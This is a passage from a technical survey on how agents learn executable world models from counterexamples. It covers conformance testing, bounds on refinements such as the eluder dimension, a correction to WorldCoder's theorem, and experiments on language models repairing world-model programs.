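Exhaustive methods come from conformance testing, in which engineers check whether a machine they can't look inside matches a specification. The best known is the W-method. If the machine passes all the method's tests and has no more states than the specification, the two give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. According to *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), the number of tests grows only polynomially with the size of the specification.

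Programs that learn finite-state machines from experiments can use such tests to find counterexamples, treating the current model as the specification (*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, 2024).

If the agent's cell and whether it has the key are all that matter in the corridor, the agent can check its model completely by trying each of the 3 actions in each of the 10 states. Nine of these 30 tests are the first steps of longer tests, so 21 episodes with 92 actions in total are enough. This guards against errors that nobody has thought of, but even here it takes about 30 times as many actions as the three-action experiment. Block, the toy world with the gripper, would need tests for 423,360 state-action pairs.

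The number of tests grows much faster when the W-method has to allow for hidden states. To allow for k of them, it inserts every possible sequence of k further actions into its tests. In the corridor, each additional hidden state multiplies the number of tests by about three, so allowing for ten multiplies it by about 59,000.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Some experiments make others impossible, so the corridor agent should test the exit before it takes the key. If it takes the key first and there are no new episodes, it can no longer find out which of the two exit models is right, but it also no longer needs to, because both make the same predictions about every situation it can still reach.

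Most of the methods above depend on resets. Random testing uses fresh episodes, and conformance tests all begin in the same starting state. Pan and colleagues allowed up to eight attempts per run, with a reset after each. Without resets, an agent can still test many situations in one long episode if it can return to the states it leaves.

In other cases the test itself does damage. One ARC-AGI-3 game has refuelling stations that work only once. Zeng and colleagues tested a version of their system that didn't stop when a prediction failed. It carried on for 42 actions, returned to a used station and ran out of energy. The full system drops its plan at the first mismatch, which limits the damage from a wrong model, but it can't restore a station it has already used.

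Before running a risky experiment, the agent should check whether any possible result would change what it does. In Lava, for example, the correct programs let the agent enter the lava, while some incorrect ones don't. A search for disagreement between them would send the agent into the lava, although the best plan is the same either way.

There are also states that no action can reach. In the game that Pan and colleagues used, the winning move uses none of the budget, but the agent can't observe this on a level that can't be won. In some runs, the agent's model counted the move as using one unit, so its proof put the minimum budget needed to win one unit too high. The agent was still right that the level was impossible, but if the budget were one unit larger, the level would be winnable and the same model would wrongly rule out a win.

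## How many refinements can a finite world require?

A finite deterministic world can supply only a limited number of counterexamples, however the agent finds them. The limit depends on what the learner assumes and how it picks its next model. For the same 16 candidate rules, the limit can be 15 refinements or 4. All these limits assume that each repaired model reproduces the whole record.

### One counterexample per untried pair

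If the agent repeats an action in a state where it has already taken that action, the environment repeats the recorded result, which a data-consistent model predicts correctly. So a counterexample can only occur at a state-action pair that is not yet in the record. Each counterexample adds a new pair to the record, and every later data-consistent model predicts that pair's result correctly. With |S| states and |A| actions, there can be at most |S| × |A| refinements.

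This limit on refinements covers the transition model and the reward model together, because each observation includes the next state, the reward and the end-of-episode flag. If the model is wrong about all three for one state-action pair, a single refinement corrects them.

The corridor has 30 pairs, and 22 remain after the one recorded episode. Each new pair the agent records lowers that number, even if the model predicted it correctly. In the three-round example, the agent recorded 12 new pairs on its way to the exit, and only two were counterexamples.

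Some learners come close to the limit. *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) describes an algorithm whose model initially predicts the highest possible reward for every action in every state. The agent acts on this model and corrects it from what it observes. When results depend on chance, it has to try each action repeatedly, but in a deterministic world once is enough.

Suppose the corridor agent has seen the one successful episode and predicts that each of the 22 untried actions ends the episode with a reward of 1. All 22 predictions are wrong. If its planner looks for the shortest route to a reward, the agent tries at least 20 of these actions, and each one requires a refinement. The other two are "left" and "right" in cell 5 with the key. The model predicts a reward at the eighth step of an episode for both of these and for the real exit, so whether the agent tries them depends on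 how the planner breaks ties.

In return, the agent can be sure that no shorter route exists. A shorter route would have to include an untried action, and none is left within seven steps of the start. If "use" in cell 2 were a shortcut, the agent would have found it. With WorldCoder's weaker constraint φ2, the agent usually needs fewer refinements but can miss a shortcut.

### Counting candidates instead of pairs

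In larger worlds, the number of pairs is too loose a limit on refinements to be useful. In Block, the toy world with the gripper, 780 recorded steps leave at least 422,580 pairs untried. But a learner that knows everything except whether the gripper stops at the end of the row or wraps around needs at most one counterexample.

Suppose a finite candidate class H contains the true model (realizability). Each counterexample permanently rules out the current model but never the true one, so there can be at most |H| − 1 refinements, however many states the world has.

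Suppose an exit has 16 levers, numbered 1 to 16. Lever i opens the exit if i is at least some threshold, a whole number from 1 to 16 that the agent doesn't know. H then contains 16 models. A learner that always adopts the lowest threshold still possible will pull lever 1, then lever 2 and so on. If the true threshold is 16, it needs all 15 refinements.

The learner can do better with the halving algorithm, which Nick Littlestone analyzed in 1988. For each pair, the learner predicts the outcome that the largest number of surviving candidates predict. If the prediction is wrong, only the candidates that predicted the real outcome survive. They can't outnumber the candidates that agreed with the learner's prediction, so at most half of the candidates survive. After m mistakes, at most |H|/2^m are left. The true model is always among them, so m is at most log₂|H|.

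For the 16 levers, the limit is log₂ 16 = 4. Suppose the threshold is 16, a tied vote counts as "opens", and the planner picks the lowest lever that should open the exit. The agent pulls levers 8, 12, 14 and 15, and none of them opens the exit. It then knows that only lever 16 works.

For the corridor, counting untried pairs gives a tighter limit on refinements than the logarithm does. Only 22 pairs are untried, but 22^22 tables fit the recorded episode, and log₂(22^22) is about 98. The logarithmic limit is looser because the halving argument allows for half the candidates surviving each mistake, while in this class only one in 22 survives.

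A vote can also take a prior into account. Give each candidate a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and predict the outcome with the most weight behind it. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, while the true model keeps its weight p, so there can be at most log₂(1/p) mistakes. If the true model has a prior weight of 1%, there can be at most six mistakes, even if the class contains billions of other models.

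Voting is rarely practical for programs. There are fewer than 2^10,001 programs of at most 10,000 bits, so a vote among them would make at most 10,000 mistakes, but the learner would have to run every surviving program for every prediction. WorldCoder and similar systems instead ask a language model for one program that fits, so the logarithmic limit doesn't apply to them.

A more basic problem is that making few mistakes doesn't guarantee quick success. If a keypad replaces the levers and only one of 16 codes opens the exit, the vote on each code starts at 15 to 1 that it fails. The vote can be wrong only once, but a planner that uses it predicts that every code will fail, so it has no reason to try any. An optimistic learner picks a code and assumes it works. It may need 15 refinements, and no method can guarantee fewer failed attempts, because each failure rules out only one code.

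In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh proposed a framework for learners that explore, in which a learner may answer "I don't know" but may not make a wrong prediction. With a finite class, the learner can predict whenever all the surviving candidates agree. When it answers "I don't know", the observation that follows removes at least one candidate, so it gives that answer at most |H| − 1 times, which is again the limit. For the keypad, the number of "I don't know" answers is a better measure of the work than the number of wrong votes.

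### The eluder dimension

The eluder dimension accounts for how much one observation reveals about other pairs, which the number of pairs and the number of candidates do not. Russo and Van Roy introduced it in 2013, and learning theorists have used it widely since. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen and Van Roy, 2013) gives a version that suits deterministic worlds.

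In a sequence of inputs, here state-action pairs, an input is independent of the earlier ones if two models in the class can agree on all the earlier inputs and still differ on this one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is independent of those before it.

To see why this limits refinements, let x₁, …, x_m be, in order, the pairs where the agent found counterexamples. Let h_i be the model in use just before the i-th counterexample, and let h* be the true model.

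- h_i and h* agree on x₁, …, x_{i−1}, because both reproduce the record and these pairs are in it.
- h_i and h* differ on x_i, because x_i is a counterexample to h_i.
- Both models belong to the candidate class, h* by realizability.

So every x_i is independent of the pairs before it, and m can't exceed the eluder dimension. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022) uses the same argument to bound the number of rounds an optimistic algorithm needs.

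The two simpler limits follow from this one. No pair can occur twice in such a sequence, because models that agree on a pair can't also differ on it. Each new pair splits at least one group of models that had agreed so far, which can happen at most |H| − 1 times. Li, Foster and colleagues state both limits together in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021).

The eluder dimension can also be far below both the number of possible models and the number of possible tests. Suppose a lamp has ten switches, any of which may be disconnected, and is lit when an odd number of the connected ones are on. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of connected switches and 1,024 settings to test, yet any data-consistent learner needs at most ten refinements.

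This is because the rule is linear in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. We can write each setting as a row of ten zeros and ones. If a new setting is the sum of some earlier ones, its result is the sum of theirs, so every model that fits the record already predicts it correctly. A counterexample must therefore be linearly independent of the earlier settings, and at most ten rows of length ten can be independent. Li, Foster and colleagues prove this for any number of switches.

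| Candidate class | Number of models | Eluder dimension | Limit for a majority vote (log₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, any outcome at the 22 untried pairs | 22^22 | 22 | 98 |
| 16 levers with a threshold | 16 | 15 | 4 |
| 16 codes, one of which works | 16 | 15 | 4 |
| 10 switches, some of them connected | 1,024 | 10 | 10 |

An unlucky learner can need as many refinements as the third column shows. For the levers, the sequence 1, 2, …, 15 has the required property because thresholds i and 16 give the same result for every lever below i but different results for lever i.

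Neural models are never exactly right, so the definition for them ignores small differences. Roughly, two functions count as agreeing on the earlier inputs if their total squared difference there is at most ε², and as differing on the next input if they are more than ε apart. For linear functions of d numbers, the dimension grows in proportion to d log(1/ε). But for a single artificial neuron of the common ReLU type that takes d numbers, Li, Foster and colleagues prove that the dimension is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2), where R limits the size of the weights. For d = 20, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this lower bound is about 10^14.

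The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* call the dimension overly pessimistic in this case, because a different algorithm can learn such neurons with far less data. Bakhtiari (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, criticizes the dimension more generally as a worst-case measure that does not account for a problem's local structure, and proposes a localized version.

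### Testing WorldCoder's theorem

Tang and colleagues prove a limit on actions instead of refinements. In the September 2024 version of their paper, the theorem says that an agent with a data-consistent and optimistic model reaches its goal after at most

D × (K + 1)

actions, if the planner is optimal and the candidate class contains the true model. D is the diameter of the state space, meaning the largest number of actions the agent could need to get from one state to another. K is what Tang and colleagues call the logical dimensionality of the class. They define a set of data points as mutually independent if, for each point, some model gets that point wrong and all the others right. K is the size of the largest such set.

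The lever example shows that the theorem is false as printed. Suppose a lever that fails drops the agent into a side room, and any action there brings the agent back. There are two states, and each can be reached from the other in one action, so D = 1.

K is 2. The observations "lever 1 fails" and "lever 2 opens the exit" are mutually independent, because a threshold of 1 contradicts only the first and a threshold of 3 contradicts only the second. No set of three observations is mutually independent, because it would include two failures or two successes. If levers 5 and 9 both fail, for example, a model that gets lever 5 wrong has a threshold of at most 5, so it also gets lever 9 wrong. If both succeed, a model that gets lever 9 wrong also gets lever 5 wrong.

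The theorem therefore guarantees success within 1 × (2 + 1) = 3 actions. But if the threshold is 16, a learner that adopts the lowest remaining threshold pulls all 16 levers and returns from the side room 15 times, for a total of 31 actions. Every model it uses fits the record and contains a route to the goal, as the theorem requires. With more levers, the agent needs more actions, but D and K stay the same.

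The mistake is in how the proof counts counterexamples. It validly removes from the record every data point that the others imply. It then adds each new counterexample to this reduced record and treats the record as one point larger each time. By that count, the record would contain more than K mutually independent points after K + 1 counterexamples, which is impossible.

But even though the earlier data don't imply a new counterexample, the new counterexample can imply some of the earlier data. After lever 1 fails, the reduced record contains that failure. When lever 2 fails, its failure implies that lever 1 fails too, because a threshold above 2 is also above 1. The proof then has to drop the failure of lever 1, which leaves one entry in the reduced record. The same thing happens with each later failure, so the record still has one entry after 15 counterexamples.

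The factor D has problems too. The proof assumes that the agent meets a counterexample within D actions, but D describes the real world, and the plan is a shortest route in the learned model, which may be longer. For example, an agent might be in a row of 100 rooms with the exit in the last one. It can walk to a neighbouring room or use a separate action for each room that takes it straight there, so D is 1. If the agent has never tried the direct actions, a model that fits the record may predict that they do nothing. The shortest plan in that model goes through all 100 rooms, and if the model's only mistake on that route is about the exit, the counterexample comes at the hundredth action. The proof also leaves out the final action that earns the reward. In a world with a single state, D is 0, so the theorem implies that the agent reaches its goal without acting.

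In the corridor, the printed limit is infinite if D covers every pair of states, because an agent that has the key can't return to a state where it doesn't have it.

The idea behind the theorem survives. An optimistic plan either succeeds or produces a counterexample, and in a finite class the counterexamples run out. To turn this into a correct limit, replace K with the eluder dimension E and D with the length of the longest plan. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has at most |S| actions. The agent meets at most E counterexamples, so it needs at most E + 1 plans and reaches the goal within

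|S| × (E + 1)

actions. This also requires an optimistic model to exist wherever the agent ends up. One does if the agent can always still reach the goal in the real environment, since the true model then qualifies.

For the levers, the corrected limit is 2 × 16 = 32 actions, one more than the agent needs in the worst case. The limit is much looser for the corridor. After the three exploratory actions in the earlier example, 27 pairs are untried, so the limit is 10 × 28 = 280 actions for a learner that considers every table. The agent in the example needed only 13 because it guessed most of the rules correctly.

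Learning theorists have studied a quantity very close to K, called the star number. It is the largest number of inputs such that, for each one, some model differs from a given base model on that input alone. According to Li, Foster and colleagues, it largely determines how many examples a learner needs when it can choose which ones to ask about. The levers fit this description, since a learner that picks levers by bisection finds the threshold in four pulls, while one that only repairs its model after each failure may need 15 refinements.

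An upper bound on the eluder dimension requires both the star number and a second quantity, the threshold dimension. The threshold dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs, each paired with a model, in which the i-th model agrees with the base model on all inputs before the i-th and differs from it on that input and all later ones. For the levers, it is 15. Li, Foster and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the eluder dimension lies between t and 4^t, where t is the larger of the star number and the threshold dimension.

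The proof starts from a long sequence of counterexamples. For every two positions i < k, the i-th model is either right or wrong about the k-th input. Ramsey's theorem guarantees that a long enough sequence contains a large group of positions where the models are right for every pair or wrong for every pair. If they are always right, the group is a set of the kind that the star number counts. If they are always wrong, the group is a threshold sequence. So a class can produce very long sequences of counterexamples only if at least one of the two numbers is large, but K alone can be small even when the sequences are arbitrarily long.

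### Reaching the goal with a wrong model

These limits cap how many counterexamples the agent can meet, but not how long it takes to find the next one after the first success. An agent that has reached its goal may stop meeting counterexamples long before its model is right. The corridor agent in the three-round example finishes with 15 untried pairs. If its guesses about them were wrong, it could make up to 15 more refinements, but it would never make them if it kept following its working route.

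An agent can't use the limit to work out how many errors remain. After two refinements out of a possible 22, there may be 20 errors left or none. In a finite class H, the agent knows that a candidate is correct only once it has refuted the other |H| − 1.

Wen and Van Roy prove a stronger result about performance. Their candidates are value functions, which give the best total reward that can follow each action in each state at each step of an episode. Their algorithm takes the action with the highest value under any remaining candidate. The number of episodes in which it earns less than the best possible reward is at most the eluder dimension of the class.

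The proof shows that each episode either earns the best possible reward or fixes the value of at least one more independent input. So if an undiscovered shortcut would earn more, the agent can miss it in only a limited number of episodes. For unrestricted tables and episodes of H steps, the limit is |S| × |A| × H, or 300 for the corridor with ten-step episodes. The factor H appears because these tables have separate values for each step. The agent may still be wrong about actions that could never improve its reward.

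Wen and Van Roy describe a chain of states where one action moves forward and the other moves back, and only a long unbroken run of forward moves earns a reward. An agent that starts with all its value estimates at 0 and explores at random needs 2^(|S|−1) episodes on average to find the reward. With 20 states, that is 524,288 episodes, while the limit for the optimistic algorithm is 20 × 2 × 20 = 800.

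They also show that no algorithm can have a better guarantee in terms of the eluder dimension alone. For any number K, they construct a class of dimension K with K separate starting situations. In each situation, one of two first actions leads to good rewards and the other to bad ones, and nothing the agent learns in one situation helps in another. Whatever the agent chooses, some world in the class makes that choice bad, so every algorithm does poorly in at least K episodes. The levers have more structure than this, which is why bisection can need fewer refinements than their eluder dimension.

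### Hidden states and long counterexamples

If the agent can't see the state, counting untried pairs no longer works, because the agent doesn't know which pair it is trying. The best-known limit for this case comes from Dana Angluin's L* algorithm of 1987, which learns a finite-state machine from its outputs. L* tries input sequences of its choice, proposes a machine, and receives either a confirmation or an input sequence on which the proposal is wrong. Each counterexample leads it to distinguish at least one state it had confused with another. If the smallest machine with the right behavior has n states, L* makes at most n proposals, the last of which is correct.

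If the corridor agent could see only its rewards, its ten states would still all be distinguishable, because each is a different number of actions from the exit, from 1 to 10. The finished episode adds an eleventh state. L* would therefore need at most 11 proposals, or 10 counterexamples, which is fewer than the table limit of 30 even though the agent sees less.

L* limits the number of refinements by running many experiments of its own between proposals, each from a fresh start. The number of experiments can grow with the square of n and with the length of the longest counterexample. L* also needs a way to confirm the correct machine or refute a wrong one. In an unknown environment, conformance tests have to do this, and the amount of testing required is exponential if there may be extra hidden states.

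The length of counterexamples matters as well as their number. When the state is visible, an error about any reachable state-action pair is at most |S| actions from the start. This is because the model and the world are in the same state until the first wrong prediction, and a shortest path to the error never visits a state twice.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for worlds with a hidden switch. In its example, an agent moves around a grid with four gene sites and tries to control a patient's symptoms. At first the symptoms tend to get worse. Once the agent has visited sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, even with other visits in between, the switch happens, and from then on the symptoms tend to improve. The agent doesn't see the switch, but it has two reliable clues: symptoms can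 get worse only before the switch, and can recover on their own only after it.

The agent represents its guess at the hidden rule as an automaton, a small machine that reads the events so far and outputs which phase should be active. A clue that contradicts this output is a counterexample. A solver then looks for the smallest automaton that fits all the stored counterexamples, trying one state, then two, and so on. This search can be slow because finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of examples is NP-hard.

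If the smallest correct automaton has n states and the current guess has q, the shortest counterexample has at most |S| × n × q steps. To prove this, Corazza and colleagues track the visible state, the state of the correct automaton and the state of the guessed one along the sequence. If the same combination occurred twice, they could cut out the steps in between, and the shorter sequence would end in the same contradiction. So a shortest counterexample never repeats any of the |S| × n × q combinations. The solver's guesses never need more than n states, so the limit is at most |S| × n².

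In the gene example, the grid has 25 cells, and the symptom and harm levels have ten values each, so there are up to 2,500 visible states. An automaton that tracks progress through the four visits needs five states. The limit is then 2,500 × 5² = 62,500 steps. The example requires far fewer, but a limit for an earlier, related method could grow exponentially with the number of visible states.

Their guarantee that the guessing eventually stops rests on the same argument as for finite classes. A refuted automaton never returns, and only finitely many automata have at most n states. But even a five-state automaton with one fixed final state and only five kinds of event has 5^20, or about 10^14, possible sets of transitions. Still, the method recovered the correct automaton in both of their test environments.

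The guarantee doesn't cover how long recovery takes, since it relies on random actions to produce each counterexample eventually. If an agent with five actions explores at random 10% of the time, each action is guaranteed a probability of only 0.02 per step, and a particular sequence of ten actions is guaranteed a probability of only about 10^−17 per episode. Episodes must also be long enough to contain the counterexample, and because n is unknown in practice, the user has to guess the length.

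## Does each counterexample lead to the right repair?

The limits on refinements apply when every repaired model reproduces the whole record. Language models sometimes fail to write a program that does this, and sometimes write one that fits the record but is wrong elsewhere.

### Three repairs for one observation

Suppose the corridor program is correct except that it has no end walls. It predicts that "right" in cell 5 leads to cell 6 and that "left" in cell 1 leads to cell 0, with or without the key, so it is wrong about four of the 30 state-action pairs. The agent walks from cell 3 to cell 5 without the key, tries "right" once more and stays where it is. At least three repairs fit this observation and everything before it:

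| Repair | New rule | Pairs still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Special case | "Right" in cell 5 without the key does nothing | 3 |
| Correct general rule | The agent can't step past either end | 0 |
| Wrong general rule | The agent can't leave cell 5 | 4 |

The special case fixes only the pair that the agent just tried. A learner that always repairs its program this way may need a separate refinement for each of the four errors, while the correct rule fixes all four at once. The rule "The agent can't leave cell 5" also fixes the prediction for "right" in cell 5 with the key. But it makes the program wrong about "left" in cell 5, which it used to predict correctly, so the repaired program has as many errors as the old one.

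WorldCoder's optimism constraint would reject "the agent can't leave cell 5", because an agent standing there without the key would have no route to the goal. It would accept the special case, since no shortest route includes a move into a wall. For the same reason, the three errors the special case leaves are harmless in this task.

A wrong prediction can also come from a bug in the code. The system in *Memento 3* (2026) keeps written rules alongside a program that implements them. After a new observation, a language model decides whether to keep both, revise the written rules or repair only the code. For example, if the written rules already included the end walls, revising them would be a mistake.

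### A rule that GPT-5.4 did not infer

In the army game, language models had trouble finding any program that fitted the counterexamples. Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini the rules of army5x5a without the piece-count tiebreak, then gave them examples in which the tiebreak decided the result.

With 54 such examples from real games and 12 rounds of correction, each model's program reached 0.959 accuracy on the acceptance test, but neither contained the tiebreak. Aguilar Martín also constructed 120 examples from positions that can't arise in play. With these, accuracy fell to 0.916 for GPT-5.4 mini's program and 0.004 for GPT-5.4's, because the models damaged correct rules while trying to fit impossible positions. Three rounds of collecting examples from the flawed program's own games didn't produce the tiebreak either. When the written rules included the tiebreak, the model coded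 it correctly on the first attempt.

Each condition had only one run, but a larger test gave the same result. In 120 runs, the models started with 40 to 200 games and were given new games at every round of correction. None of the resulting programs contained the tiebreak.

Aguilar Martín later found that the software cut off each error message in the feedback after 200 characters and left out the correct values, although the heading indicated they would be included. The initial prompt showed only the first 30 transitions, and the tiebreak can't apply before move 100. The models had therefore rarely seen the rule applied, so the 120 runs are weak evidence of whether they could have inferred it. The test with 54 examples may have had the same problem.

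Aguilar Martín corrected the feedback messages and did 12 new runs, six with each model. For a position decided by the tiebreak, the messages now showed that the program had returned 0 for both players when the right answer was 1 and −1. Still, none of the 12 programs contained the tiebreak. Nine runs got stuck at an accuracy of about 0.999, with only the tiebreak positions wrong. The other three ended between 0.11 and 0.59.

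Those nine runs are the clearest evidence that the model failed to infer the rule, since it had the correct results. The limits on refinements don't apply here because the learner never found a program that fitted the record.

The GPT-5.4 version in these tests dates from March 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, so current models might do better.

### A wall and a disc

The same two models did much better on some continuous worlds in Aguilar Martín's follow-up, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, which used experiments from July 2026. In one of these worlds, a cart moves along a track with a wall at position 8. If the cart would pass the wall, its position becomes exactly 8 and its speed 0. In another, a pendulum hits a stop at a fixed angle. The models received the equations of motion without the wall or the stop, along with 40 random runs.

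When those runs included at least one collision, the models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. Many attempts shared the same random runs, so they aren't all independent. The attempts used 56 samples of runs, and for 50 of those samples, every attempt produced the exact rule.

The six failures resemble the wrong repairs in the corridor. Two programs handled only special cases, and neither reproduced its own sample. One of them, for a wall at position 4, stopped the cart only if it was about to land within 0.15 of the wall at a speed of at most 2.5, so a faster cart could pass through. The other four programs had the correct stop for the pendulum but added one on the opposite side, where the sample contained no evidence. All four fitted their samples, and three also passed a test on fresh random runs.

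The models failed completely when the missing rule involved a two-dimensional region. In the world that tested this, an object moves on a plane and freezes if its next step would take it into one of two disc-shaped patches, or square patches in some versions. In 156 attempts where the sample contained evidence of a patch, no program had the right region. In the main experiment, half of the programs used a straight boundary instead of a disc and blocked everything beyond it.

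Control experiments varied what the models knew in advance:

| What the model was told | Attempts with the exact region |
|---|---|
| The complete rule | All |
| The patches are discs, and where their centres are | 20 of 20 |
| The patches are discs | 0 of 20 |

The models could therefore write the rule as code and, given the discs' centres, work out a missing radius. They failed when they also had to work out the centres.

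In 12 of the 20 samples, the data were good enough for a least-squares fit, which finds the circle closest to a set of points, to recover the centre and radius of a disc to within a tenth of the radius. Changing the starting positions so that the collisions covered a wider arc of the disc let the fit succeed in all 20. GPT-5.4 still succeeded in none, even when told that the region was a disc.

Another version stopped the object at the disc's edge instead of freezing it where it was. Every sample contained three different points on the edge, which are enough to determine the circle exactly, but the models recovered the region in 0 of 40 attempts.

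Arithmetic may explain the difference between the wall and the disc. The model can copy the number that the wall rule needs, 8, from any collision with the wall, but it has to combine several collisions with a disc to work out the disc's centre. It had to do this by reading transitions as text, because the experiments gave it no tool for fitting curves. A coding agent that can run Python could do the least-squares calculation, so these results may not apply to such agents.

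### Repairs by other recent models

Some newer language models have repaired programs well when the counterexamples showed the correct values. In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, Dubray (2026) had four Claude models write executable models of real software. Each Claude model then received the transitions its program had got wrong, with the real and predicted results, and rewrote the program.

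One system was a lock that lets only one operating-system thread use a resource at a time. Claude Fable 5's program reproduced 14 of 28 recorded transitions before the repair and all 28 afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 also reached 28 in one round, as did Sonnet 4.6 in two of three runs. Haiku 4.5 didn't improve in three rounds.

Dubray checked whether the successful repairs only handled special cases. The 28 transitions contained just eight different combinations of state and action. The repaired programs were also right on the ten combinations missing from the record, and their code had no list of memorised cases. These ten combinations are a weak test by themselves, because nothing should change in any of them.

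The harder system was an implementation of Raft, a protocol that lets several servers agree on a shared log. Each Claude model wrote five programs, and none of the 20 passed every check at first. After one round of repair, the results were:

| Model | Programs that passed every check | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4 of 5 | Reproduced all 97 recorded transitions but failed another check |
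| Opus 4.8 | 2 of 5 | Reproduced 95 of 97 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 5 | Three became much worse |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | All reproduced 93 of 97 and failed on the same four |

Sonnet's rewrites fixed the transitions in the feedback but broke others. In one case, the number of correct transitions fell from 95 to 47. A system that rechecked only the reported errors would have counted that rewrite as a success, so the system has to test each repaired program against the whole record.

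These tests were easier than the army game in that the Claude models had the software's source code when they wrote their first versions, and locks and Raft are both well known. The results show that stronger models can use detailed counterexamples to correct a program, but not that they would infer an unfamiliar rule from play alone.

*OPINE-World* tested repairs after the developers changed one mechanic in a game. A small correction to the code improved predictions on transitions the system hadn't seen.

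Removing a rule may be harder than adding one. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on business systems whose rules changed. All three revised a rule that had changed and added one that was new, but none removed a rule that no longer applied. Requiring a perfect fit to the whole record wouldn't solve this, because the old observations still support the outdated rule.

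### Keeping more than one repair

When several repairs fit, the agent can keep all of them and plan with their combined predictions, as Hwang and Won (2026) do in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*.

The simulation had 24 devices, each with two stages, A and B. Each stage has a hidden rule that determines which settings of four switches it accepts. A job succeeds if stage A and then stage B accept the chosen settings. If either rejects them, a backup completes the job with a penalty of 8. Before the jobs began, the system saw six observations for each hidden rule. GPT-6 Astra wrote one rule that fitted them, and the system listed every other rule in a small formal language that also fitted them.

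In the main version, GPT-6 Astra's rule received half the weight, and the other half was spread equally over all the rules that fitted. Let p_A and p_B be the resulting probabilities that the two stages accept their settings, and c_A and c_B the costs of running the stages. The expected cost of trying a pair of settings is then

c_A + p_A c_B + 8(1 − p_A p_B).

The agent pays for stage A in any case, for stage B only if A accepts, and for the backup unless both accept.

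The agent can also run a test, which adds to the job's cost. In one recorded job, 20 rules remained for stage A and nine for stage B, and the lowest-cost choice was to use the backup immediately, at a cost of 8. Testing one setting at stage B cost 1. Based on the weights, stage B would accept the setting with probability 0.278, which would reduce the best expected cost to 3.41. A rejection would leave it at 8. The expected net saving was therefore about 0.278 × (8 − 3.41) − 1 = 0.28, so the agent ran the test.

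Stage B accepted the setting, which ruled out four of its nine candidate rules. The agent then completed the job for 3.25, or 4.25 including the test. An agent that relied only on GPT-6 Astra's rule would have used the backup and paid 8. But an agent that gave all the rules equal weight would have chosen the successful settings without a test and paid 3.25.

Before any testing, keeping the alternatives reduced costs across all jobs by 2.14% compared with committing to GPT-6 Astra's rule. Cheap tests could reduce costs further, but on isolated jobs the benefit could disappear when the agent also had to pay to reset the device and prepare the test.

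Hwang and Won also ran a version in which the agent did many jobs in a row and learned from each result. With half the weight on GPT-6 Astra's rule, choosing tests by their expected value cost 3.33% less than choosing them at random. Using equal weights and no tests cost even less, so the extra weight on the language model's repair was a disadvantage once ordinary work provided enough evidence.

This method runs a test only if the result could change the agent's plan, unlike a search for disagreement between models. In the corridor, it would not test "left" in cell 1 to distinguish the special case from the correct wall rule, because the best route is the same under both.

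Every hidden rule was in the small formal language, which made the experiment easy in one respect because the true rule was always among the candidates.

### Checking a patch on other recordings

A system that keeps only one program can still be selective about its repairs. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds programs for text environments, such as a simulated household or the word game Wordle, from recordings of earlier play.

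PatchWorld first has a language model write a complete program from selected transitions that show each type of action both succeeding and failing. It then replays recorded episodes, groups the errors and gives the language model up to 16 counterexamples. The model rewrites the whole program, and PatchWorld accepts the new version only if its score improves on a separate set of validation recordings.

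If the corridor's validation recordings included a collision with the left-hand wall, the general rule would correct the model's error there, but the special case for "right" in cell 5 wouldn't. Checking the full set also protects against rewrites like Sonnet's, which fix a few errors and cause many more.

The check is not fully independent, because PatchWorld also uses validation recordings during repair when they are available. A program could raise its score by memorising the failures it was shown, so Bai and colleagues evaluate the finished programs on a third set of recordings.

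Memorising text can also improve predictions while making decisions worse. One version of PatchWorld stores the exact wording of situations it recognises, and it predicted observations more accurately than the version without this memory. But an agent that used the program to look one step ahead made better decisions with the version without the memory, succeeding in 76.4% of tasks on average across seven environments. Much of the text in an observation is the same whichever action the agent takes, so predicting it correctly doesn't help the agent choose.

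### Simplicity and replay in ARC-AGI-3

Another way to avoid special cases is to ask for simpler code. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent that writes a program for each game and checks it against all past observations. The agent also regularly rewrites the program to replace special cases with shared rules. It completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12 out of 100 with GPT-5.5, compared with eight games and a score of 41.29 with GPT-5.4. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time.

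A preference for short code wouldn't rule out the incorrect rule "the agent can't leave cell 5", because it is about as short as the correct rule for the walls. Repeated rewriting to simplify a program can also damage it if it is only partly right.

Since the first agent combined several techniques, Rodionov's follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), compared four versions of a simpler agent on the same games:

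- The textual version keeps a written description of the game.
- The executable version also has to maintain a program and a planner.
- The simplified version adds regular prompts to simplify the program.
- The verified version also has to reproduce every recorded observation exactly, and receives templates and checking tools for this.

Each cell in the table gives the score, followed by token use in millions, weighted by price. An output token counts as 1, an uncached input token as 1/6, and a cached input token as 1/60. "High" and "extra high" are settings for how much the model reasons.

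| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (81) | 33.54 (66) | 30.60 (127) | 39.16 (148) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 (98) | 44.72 (104) | 53.10 (177) | 53.72 (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (63) | 51.16 (54) | 58.35 (138) | 65.64 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 (68) | 69.70 (74) | 73.09 (163) | 74.78 (222) |

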